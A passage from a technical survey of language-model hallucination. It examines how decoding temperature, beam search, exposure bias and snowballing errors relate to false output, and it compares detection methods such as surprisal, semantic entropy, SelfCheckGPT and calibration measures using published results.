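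In Roig's comparisons of four temperature settings, zero produced the least fabrication in 42 of 90 cases, and the other three settings averaged 16 each. If temperature made no difference, each setting would be best about a quarter of the time, so the results don't quite support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. Still, zero was often not the best choice, and with long documents some models fell into endless loops up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

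The effects were also small. With the shortest documents, the best and worst temperatures for a model typically differed by about 2 percentage points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Even at its best temperature, the median model fabricated answers to roughly a quarter of the questions about things that did not exist.

### False statements made of likely tokens

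Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable token, so any falsehoods that remain cannot come from sampling an improbable one. Lee and colleagues examined the errors their largest model still made in this setting. Some confused similar named entities. For example, the model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, another American novelist who writes similar books. Other errors were inventions, such as the claim that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister.

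Lee and colleagues blame wrong associations learned from the training text, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, focusing the training on predicting the second half of each sentence. They also put the article's title in front of each sentence to make clear whom "he" or "she" referred to. With nucleus sampling unchanged, the error rate fell from 52.4 to 31.6 per cent, a bigger improvement than switching the original model to greedy decoding. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which concerns industrial uses, likewise argues that lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot correct associations that are missing, outdated or wrong.

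The most probable token can still have a low probability, as with the 0.3 for the bridge, and a defender of the low-probability account could point to such cases. But the problem there is the model's uncertainty, and avoiding improbable tokens would not help because every available token is improbable.

### When the most probable output is a bad one

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, so a better search might find something more accurate. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this for machine translation by finding the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. This is feasible because adding a token never raises a text's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is less probable than a complete one it has already found.

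The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for ordinary beam search. Beam search scored higher because it missed the most probable translation more than half the time.

Length is the main reason an empty translation can be the most probable output. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending at once, and a good translation has twenty tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The good translation's probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the empty one is more probable. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to have the same length as the human reference, exact search did slightly better than beam search on the sentences they could test (37.9 against 37.0 BLEU). The result shows that the most probable output can be useless, but it does not show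 hallucination, because an empty translation states nothing false.

Wang and Sennrich provide evidence on hallucination itself. In their medical translation system, a wider beam search produced more hallucinations on unfamiliar texts:

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| With minimum risk training added | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Hallucinations became more common with a wider beam. A wider beam finds more probable translations, so by the low-probability account hallucinations should have become rarer. Wang and Sennrich attribute the rise to unrelated sentences whose later tokens can be at least as probable as those of the correct translation. Suppose the correct translation has a probability of 0.5 at every token, and an unrelated sentence has 0.1 at the first token and 0.6 at each later one. Greedy decoding drops the unrelated sentence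 at the first token, but a wide beam keeps it, and by the tenth token it is the more probable of the two. Only its first token is improbable, so the account is partly right about how such a sentence begins but wrong about the rest.

### Typical text

People don't write the most probable text either. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has about 60 heads. The average surprisal of the all-heads sequence is 0.74 bits per flip, below the coin's entropy of 0.97 bits. A typical sequence is one whose average surprisal is close to the entropy.

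Meister and colleagues propose that in natural-sounding text each word's surprisal is close to the entropy at that point, so that words are neither too predictable nor too surprising. Measurements on human-written text broadly fit this. Their decoder ranks tokens by the gap between surprisal and entropy,

$$\left|\,H + \log_2 p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})\,\right|$$

and keeps those with the smallest gaps until their total probability reaches a threshold. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.96 bits. The surprisal of the second token is 2.32 bits and that of the first is 1 bit, so the second ranks higher. At a threshold of 0.2, one of the settings in their experiments, the decoder would discard the most probable token.

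This decoder reduced repetition, and people rated its stories about as high in quality as those from other sampling methods. The ratings did not measure truth. On the bridge question, all four years have a surprisal close to the entropy of 1.97 bits, so a false year is as typical as the true one.

A decoder can also penalise uncertainty instead of avoiding improbable tokens. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, changed beam search to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each candidate's log-probability. They ran several copies of a model and distinguished two cases. In one, every copy might split its probability evenly among the same three words. In the other, each copy might put nearly all its probability on a different one of the three. Each word's average probability is about a third in both examples, so it doesn't show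 whether the copies' predictions differ. Penalising this disagreement reduced hallucination with less loss in standard quality scores than penalising total uncertainty did.

### Exposure bias

Even if improbable tokens are rarely false in themselves, choosing one might cause the model to make false statements later. The usual explanation is exposure bias, meaning that ordinary training rarely has a model continue from its own mistakes.

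An example from Wang and Sennrich shows how this can go wrong. Their medical translation system was given a German sentence from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", which means "so do not listen to those who deny the truth". It produced "Do not drive or use machines". "Do not" reflects the German "nicht", and the rest is what usually follows those words in a medicine leaflet. After "Do not", the output depended more on the words the model had already produced than on the source.

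On medical texts, the system hallucinated in only 1 to 2 per cent of translations, although it had no more practice at recovering from mistakes there. Exposure bias therefore seems to do serious damage mainly when the text is unfamiliar to the model. Wu and colleagues, whom Wang and Sennrich cite, had disputed its importance, arguing that the literature overstates error propagation and that later words are partly just harder to translate. Minimum risk training, which lets a model learn from its own output, reduced the hallucinations by up to about a fifth, so most of them either had another cause or came from exposure bias that the training did not remove.

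### Defending an early mistake

A chatbot's early mistake is often the answer itself. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps: whether a number is prime, whether a series of flights connects two cities, and whether any US senator from a given state attended a given university. With greedy decoding, both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" before explaining their answer. GPT-4 was wrong 83 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 60 per cent.

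GPT-4 answered that 9677, a prime number, was not prime and that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) When asked separately, it answered correctly that 13 does not divide 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of its own false explanations when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations because they result from staying consistent with an earlier error, not from a lack of knowledge.

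The correct answer to all of these checks was "no", so a general tendency to say "no" would inflate the recognition rates. That tendency can't fully explain them, because the models' original mistake on the flight and senator questions was a false "yes".

Changing the temperature barely affected GPT-4's error rate, which was 83.4 per cent at temperature 0, 82.5 per cent at 0.6 and 81.7 per cent at 0.9. But when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", so that the reasoning came before the answer, the error rate fell to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4 and 9.4 per cent for ChatGPT.

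Zhang and colleagues had no access to the models' token probabilities, but they used greedy decoding, so the false factors were made up of the most probable token at each step. After "No, 9677 is not prime", a reader would expect a factorisation. In Minhyeok Lee's reinforcement theorem, one low-probability token leads to another, whereas here one false statement leads to others that the context makes likely.

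### The 1 per cent argument

A well-known argument treats compounding as a fatal flaw. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put it on a slide for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then for an answer of *n* tokens

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

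If errors are independent and each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, only about 37 per cent of 100-token answers (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be correct. At 1,000 tokens, about 1 in 23,000 would be correct.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. The arithmetic is correct, but language models violate all three assumptions.

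The share of answers that contain an error depends on whether token errors are independent. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens are wrong, an average of one per 100-token answer. If wrong tokens come in runs of ten, because one mistake leads to the next, and no answer has more than one run, then only one answer in ten contains an error and 90 per cent are correct. For a given average error rate, this snowballing concentrates errors in fewer answers than if they were independent.

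The chain rule gives a version that needs no independence. Let $e_t$ be the probability of an error at token *t* when everything before it is correct. Then

$$P(\text{no errors}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

and everything depends on how $e_t$ varies. In "The bridge opened in 1931", nearly all the risk is in the year. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model on this observation, with one error rate for a small number *k* of key tokens and a much lower one for the others:

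$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

According to one measurement, about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only nine tokens in a 100-token answer each carry a 1 per cent risk of error, about 91 per cent of such answers are correct.

This slows the decline but doesn't necessarily end it. If key tokens stay at 9 per cent of the text, a 1,000-token answer has 90 of them and is correct 40 per cent of the time, and accuracy still decays exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, but nobody has measured *k* together with the two error rates. They call their framework a synthesis rather than a derivation. Also, a token that depends on distant context isn't necessarily more likely to introduce a falsehood.

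*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. It derives a decline in quality from the premise that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo a mistake. This premise suits a single final answer in which every token counts, but not a model that writes "13 divides 9677", does the division, finds a remainder of 5 and takes the claim back. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that the opposing defence of next-token prediction, which relies on the chain rule, is also weak. The chain rule guarantees that some next-token predictor fits any distribution perfectly, but not that small errors in a real predictor stay small.

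### Errors over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors compound on a task that was otherwise very easy. The prompt gave a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

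Accuracy on each new turn also fell, so a constant error rate did not explain the decline. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. At turn 100, models did worse than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length alone had some effect. They did worse still as the share of errors rose, and this was true of larger models too. This is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because the experimenters controlled the earlier errors directly, though the mistakes were in arithmetic and not in recalled facts.

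The effect disappeared in reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering. Errors in the record did not make them less accurate. They also completed far longer tasks within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All these models generate text one token at a time, and written reasoning adds tokens. If every extra token carried a fixed and irreversible risk of error, the reasoning should have made the models less reliable.

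## How well low probability and high entropy detect hallucinations

Low probability may be a useful warning sign of hallucination, even though a decoder that always picks the most likely token still produces false statements. If models are wrong more often when their tokens are improbable or their distributions are spread out, users could check the doubtful answers and trust the rest. A detector gives each output a score, such as its average surprisal, and researchers test whether hallucinations score higher than correct outputs.

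The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct output. Suppose two false answers have average surprisals of 5 and 2 bits per token, and two true answers have 3 and 1. The false answer has the higher surprisal in three of the four possible false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Uncertain words in captions and table descriptions

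Xiao and Wang, who penalised uncertainty in beam search, also measured how often uncertain words are false. They define the probability of hallucination at each step as the total probability of all the tokens that would be false there:

$$P(\text{hallucination at step } t) = \sum_{v \in V_h} p(v \mid c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the source and the text so far, and $V_h$ is the set of tokens that would be false in that context. Unlike Minhyeok Lee's definition, this one counts likely falsehoods as well as unlikely ones.

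Entropy is only loosely related to the probability of hallucination. If a photograph shows a young dog, a captioning model might give "dog" a probability of 0.5, "puppy" 0.25, "cat" 0.125 and "fox" 0.125. "Cat" and "fox" are false, so the probability of hallucination is 0.25. The entropy is 1.75 bits, with 1 bit from the two correct words and 0.75 bits from the two false ones. But a false word with a probability of 0.99 would contribute only 0.014 bits, so low entropy does not guarantee a low probability of hallucination.

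Xiao and Wang grouped verbs from four captioning models by the entropy at the step that produced them, and checked by hand whether each verb suited the picture. They labelled 400 captions per model.

| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.9% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Above 4.0 | 31.0% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 43.8% |

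False verbs became much more common as entropy rose, as did false object names. Even in the highest-entropy group, though, most verbs were correct.

Xiao and Wang also tested whether disagreement between copies of a model is a better sign of hallucination than the uncertainty within each copy. They measured the disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty, as the entropy of the copies' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual copies. For example, if three copies each give a different one of three words a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.58 bits but each copy has only 0.16, which leaves 1.42 bits of disagreement. The uncertainty within the copies, called aleatoric, comes from the data, for example when several words would be suitable. Epistemic uncertainty correlated more strongly with hallucination in all four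 models (0.27 to 0.36, against 0.13 to 0.30), but neither correlation was strong.

The contrast was sharper for whole sentences. Xiao and Wang trained another model to describe selected cells in Wikipedia tables and compared sentences with high, medium and low average entropy, taking 5 per cent of the output for each group. Human raters found 41 per cent of the high-entropy sentences faithful to the table, compared with 79 per cent of the medium group and 99 per cent of the low group. Comparing the extremes makes the relationship look stronger than it would across all sentences. The raters also judged only 46 per cent of the high-entropy sentences fluent.

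### Translations detached from their source

Machine translation provides some of the best evidence for the low-probability account. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English system and ran it on about 1.3 million sentences outside its training data. They selected 3,415 translations that at least one of several detectors had ranked as suspicious, and professional translators labelled them. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations.

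The average log-probability of the output's tokens, which a translation system calculates anyway, was the best detector that needed no human translation for comparison. It performed about as well as COMET, a program that compares the output with a human translation.

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) later measured an overall AUROC of 0.834 for the detector on the same translations, but the score varied a lot by type of hallucination. The last column of the table gives the share of other translations the detector also flags when the threshold is set to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations.

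| Type | Example of output | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached from the source | "The staff were very friendly and helpful", for a sentence about moving into rooms and enjoying the view | 0.956 | 4.6% |
| Strongly detached | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm", for a complaint about the price of bus and metro tickets there | 0.802 | 65.4% |
| Repetitive | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" | 0.711 | 73.0% |

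Repetition probably makes later words easier to predict, which would explain why low probability is a poorer sign of repetitive hallucinations.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.834 can still raise many false alarms. When it is set to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations, it also flags 59 per cent of the other translations. In this collection, that would mean about 265 hallucinations found and about 1,840 false alarms. Hallucinations would be a much smaller share of the output in ordinary use, so there would probably be even more false alarms for each hallucination found.

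The definition of hallucination also favours the detector. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins did not count wrong names, dates or numbers as hallucinations, because such errors are failed attempts to translate part of the text. The results therefore show that improbable translations are often unrelated to the German source. They do not show that low probability reveals a single wrong year in an otherwise good translation.

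False alarms matter less if responding to them takes little effort. The same experimenters generated ten alternatives for each of 200 flagged translations by randomly switching off parts of the network, and a quality-estimation program picked the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. So in most cases, a slightly altered version of the model could translate the sentence properly.

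### Certainty in dialogue

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the test to conversation in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. They gave models a piece of text and the conversation so far, and an automatic classifier judged whether each reply was faithful to the text. In four models of 117 million to 3 billion parameters, replies with a higher average log-probability contained hallucinations less often, with correlations from −0.17 to −0.27. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variance, so average log-probability is a weak predictor of whether any single reply contains a hallucination.

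Wan and colleagues found probability more useful for choosing between replies to the same message. With nucleus sampling, picking the most probable of five replies raised the share of faithful replies from the smallest model from 91.2 to 97.6 per cent on one dataset and from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent on another. But for one model, faithfulness on a third dataset fell from 26.4 to 23.8 per cent.

They also scored each reply by how well it agreed in meaning with the other samples. This score correlated less with hallucination than average log-probability did, but choosing the reply with the most agreement usually improved faithfulness too. With beam search, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 raised the share of faithful replies from 71.6 to 78.1 per cent when choosing by agreement, but gave no improvement when choosing by probability.

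### Semantic entropy

Agreement in meaning matters because a model can know an answer and still be unsure how to phrase it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) by calculating entropy over meanings instead of strings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model checks.
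3. Add up the probabilities in each group and calculate the entropy of the totals.

For groups *g* with total probabilities *P*(*g*), the semantic entropy is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

For instance, a model might answer a question about the capital of Australia in four ways:

| Answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.4 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.3 | Canberra |
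| "It's Canberra" | 0.2 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 0.1 | Sydney |

The entropy over the four strings is 1.85 bits. The groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 1.38 bits are uncertainty about wording.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues apply the method to confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes from one sample to the next, as when a model guesses a birthday. They present confabulations as a subset of hallucinations and do not claim to detect the rest. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

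*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a version of semantic entropy that uses the share of samples in each group instead of the model's probabilities. If nine out of ten sampled answers are Canberra and one is Sydney, the result is again 0.47 bits. This estimate is unreliable when the sample is small. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten answers will be Canberra, which would make the estimated entropy zero.

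Grouping answers by meaning is also difficult. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not vice versa, so the two answers go into separate groups even though they are compatible. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes this problem and proposes using the logical relations between answers.

Long answers pose another problem, since two paragraphs rarely have exactly the same meaning. If each of ten samples forms its own group, the count-based entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, whether the paragraphs differ in one detail or in everything. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) notes that the count-based version can become constant and that the original version often reverts to string-level entropy. The paper replaces the groups with degrees of similarity between pairs of answers, and reports better detection on nine datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translation.

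### Checking an answer against other samples

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also samples repeatedly. It compares a model's answer with other answers the model gives to the same prompt, and treats a statement as suspect if the other answers do not support it. It needs only the text, so it works on chatbots whose developers withhold token probabilities.

A simple form of the comparison, which *SelfCheck-Eval* describes, counts how often each token appears in the samples. The answer under test joins the samples, so every token in it has a count of at least one. The estimated probability of token *t* is then

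$$\hat p(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + 1}{N + |V|}$$

where *N* is the total number of tokens and |*V*| is the number of distinct ones. If five samples and the answer contain 60 tokens in total, 20 of them distinct, a year that appears only in the answer has an estimated probability of 2/80, or a surprisal of 5.3 bits. A year that appears once in all six texts has a probability of 7/80 and a surprisal of 3.5 bits. To allow for synonyms, *SelfCheck-Eval* adds the probabilities of tokens with very similar meanings.

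This is another version of the low-probability account, in which the probabilities come from the samples. It ignores word order and context, so it treats unusual but accurate words as suspicious and misses mistakes that appear in every sample.

The extra samples do not always improve detection. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) compared several detectors on four sets of questions, using two models that are now old, LLaMA-2-7B and OPT-6.7B. Measured by AUROC, perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat semantic entropy in five of the eight comparisons and SelfCheckGPT in four. With LLaMA-2 on TriviaQA, the three detectors scored almost the same, with 0.721 for perplexity and 0.732 for each of the others. With the same model on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, none did much better than guessing. Perplexity scored 0.568, semantic entropy 0.622 and SelfCheckGPT 0.530.

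Results for newer models are similar. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six measures of uncertainty on models including Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode turned off. They measured how much discarding the most uncertain answers first improves accuracy. On their scale, 0 means no better than discarding answers at random and 1 means as good as discarding all the wrong answers first. AmbigQA, the second dataset in the table, contains many ambiguous questions.

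| Measure | TriviaQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sequence probability among the answers | 0.738 | 0.483 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.421 |
| CoCoA | 0.753 | 0.538 |
| All six measures together | 0.787 | 0.555 |

CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about its greedy answer by the average difference in meaning between that answer and the samples. It did slightly better than sequence probability alone, while semantic entropy did worse. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which discards the probability of the answer the user will see, and that probability may be useful. The scores may be somewhat too high because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final test.

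### Calibration before and after post-training

A good detector does not have to be calibrated. A model might give a probability of 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.95 to all its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident about the wrong answers, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the two groups perfectly. Earlier research had found translation systems miscalibrated, yet their average log-probability was still a good detector. Nor does calibration make a model's probabilities a good detector. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0.6 and 60 per cent of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

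Researchers measure calibration error by sorting answers into groups with similar probabilities. They find the gap between each group's mean probability and its share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training, the training stages that turn a base model into a chatbot. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, with a calibration error of 0.007. Post-training raised the error about tenfold, to 0.074. The result covers questions with a few fixed options, where a single token can represent each answer. In free text, an answer's probability also depends on its wording and length.

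Later training methods differ in their effect on calibration. Damani and colleagues tested a calibration reward that improved it, but they measured the confidence the model stated in words, so their figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's token probabilities.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compared base and post-trained versions of three newer models. They measured how well uncertainty estimates rank questions, rather than how well calibrated they are. For TriviaQA, the score is the chance that, in a pair of questions, the model gives the right answer less probability on the question with the higher estimated uncertainty.

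| Model | Semantic entropy, base → post-trained | Sequence probability, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 → 0.73 | 0.74 → 0.69 |

Post-training weakened both detectors in Gemma and Qwen but strengthened them in Llama. The decline was much larger for semantic entropy, which lost most of its lead over sequence probability. A likely reason is that post-training can make a model's samples more alike, so they reflect less of its uncertainty. But the models also differ in their training data and methods, and the comparison does not identify which difference matters.

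Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested versions of Llama and Qwen that had extra training to preserve a range of valid answers, and found that their errors were only marginally easier to predict.

### Labels and answer length

All these scores depend on which answers are labeled hallucinations. Human checking is expensive, so many researchers use ROUGE to compare each answer with a short reference and label the answer false if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how this labeling affects the results.

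The method used in that paper, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Suppose the reference is "1932" and the model answers "The bridge opened to traffic in the spring of 1932". Only one of the answer's ten words matches, so the score is 0.18 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "in 1932" and the model answers "in 1931", half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the false answer counts as correct.

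For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people checked 200 answers from the open model Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini's labels scored 0.72 on the paper's measure of agreement with these people, while ROUGE scored 0.14. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary answers.

The experimenters then used the judge's labels to recalculate the AUROC of existing detectors. The table gives results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

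| Model and questions | Perplexity, ROUGE → judge | Semantic entropy, ROUGE → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.836 → 0.729 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.843 → 0.627 | 0.726 → 0.707 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.778 → 0.742 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.733 → 0.789 | 0.769 → 0.832 |

On NQ-Open, perplexity looked like a strong detector for Mistral with ROUGE labels but was only slightly better than guessing with the judge's labels. The paper reports a drop of 45.9 per cent, which is the difference divided by the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31 per cent. For Llama, switching to the judge's labels made little difference on NQ-Open and raised the scores of both perplexity and semantic entropy on TriviaQA. ROUGE therefore does not inflate every result, and semantic entropy was less sensitive to the labels than perplexity.

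The main cause seems to be length. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 on ROUGE, whether or not they were true, so a detector whose score rises or falls with length can appear to work without detecting falsehood. Perplexity had a correlation with length of 0.84 in Llama and −0.42 in Mistral, and semantic entropy had correlations of 0.44 and 0.63. When the experimenters repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

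Length remained informative even with the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five examples, the average AUROC scores on three sets of questions were:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
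| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Answer length detected hallucinations better than perplexity did for Mistral, and nearly as well as semantic entropy did for both models. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that false answers are longer because models elaborate to keep them coherent and because early errors lead to further ones. Another possible reason is that the judge's labels counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I don't have enough information to answer that" is much longer than a year or a name but states nothing false.

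ROUGE is hard to replace. *The Illusion of Progress* found that BLEU and three more elaborate automatic measures had lower AUROC against the judge's labels than ROUGE did. Strict and lenient grading can also give very different error rates for the same answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues graded Qwen3-14B's answers on AmbigQA with two automatic methods, and the average scores were 0.53 and 0.33. One method accepted "2001" where the reference was "2001 fiscal year", and the other did not.

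### Questions with several right answers

High entropy is a good sign of error only if the question has one right answer. Tomov and colleagues explain that in this case, high entropy guarantees that the model is not confident in the right answer. On the bridge question, for example, no year has a probability above 0.3, so the right year has a surprisal of at least 1.74 bits.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how well the model predicts right answers overall. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.98, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.02 and a surprisal of at least 5.64 bits. If the right answers have an average surprisal of 0.5 bits across all questions, such confident errors can make up at most 0.5/5.64, or about 9 per cent, of the questions, because any more would push the average above 0.5.

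Neither argument works when several answers are right. A model asked to name one component of the fire triangle can correctly answer heat, fuel or oxygen. If it gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, the entropy is 1.58 bits, close to the maximum for three options, but every answer is true. If it gave the same probabilities to three possible birthdays for one person, it would be guessing. No calculation that uses only these probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

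To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated how often each right answer appears in Wikipedia and measured how far each model's probabilities were from those frequencies. They used 468 questions with several right answers and 2,553 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on the questions with several answers and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. Sequence probability fell to between 0.49 and 0.56 on the questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many detectors ranked the models' predictions in the wrong order more often than the right one.

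These low scores do not directly measure failure to detect hallucinations, because the test compares a model's probabilities with the frequencies in Wikipedia. It counts a model that always answers "oxygen" as badly mistaken, even though that answer is always right. The mathematical point still holds, since entropy cannot show whether the competing answers are all true.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they predicted whether answers were wrong and counted any of the listed right answers as correct. Semantic entropy tracked errors closely on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. One example asks how many levels there are in Pac-Man. The game has 256 levels, but 21 is also a valid answer because the difficulty stops rising after that many. Using semantic entropy alone, they predicted a 73.8 per cent chance of error. Adding an estimate of the question's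 ambiguity reduced the predicted chance to zero.

Such estimates generally improved predictions. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score on the scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.641 to as much as 0.761. Ambiguity may not account for all of this improvement. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the dataset's own ambiguity labels instead, the score rose only to 0.673. Another measure, based on how a model's answers change when the prompt includes its earlier ones, rose from 0.204 to about 0.57 with the estimates but did not improve with the labels. The researchers suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimates could also contain other information about likely errors, since the program that produces them uses measures of the model's uncertainty.

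The source of the ambiguity also affects how much it harms detection. In *MAQA* (2024), AUROC fell much more for questions that ask for several answers than for questions with unclear wording. An unclear question usually asks for only one answer, so a model may choose one interpretation and answer with low entropy.

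## Probable falsehoods and improbable truths

A detector can be useful even if it makes mistakes, but a definition has to classify cases correctly. If hallucination is low-probability text, false statements should be improbable and true ones probable. There are four combinations to consider:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | "Canberra" as the capital of Australia | "Hydrogen gas" as what concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off |
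| Improbable | "U.S. of A." as the most populous nation in North America | "3 July" as Adam Kalai's birthday |

The definition gives the right result for the Canberra example and for the birthday, for which DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date on each attempt. It fails to count the false answer about the acid as a hallucination, because one model gave that answer a probability of 0.98, and it wrongly counts "U.S. of A." as one.

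### Certain errors about familiar facts

The acid example comes from Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They looked for questions that a model can answer correctly but gets wrong with high certainty when the surrounding text changes. They tested small models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

To test whether a model could answer a question, they prompted it with three solved examples followed by the question. They generated one answer with greedy decoding and five by sampling at temperature 0.5. They classified the answer as known if the model's responses consistently matched the reference.

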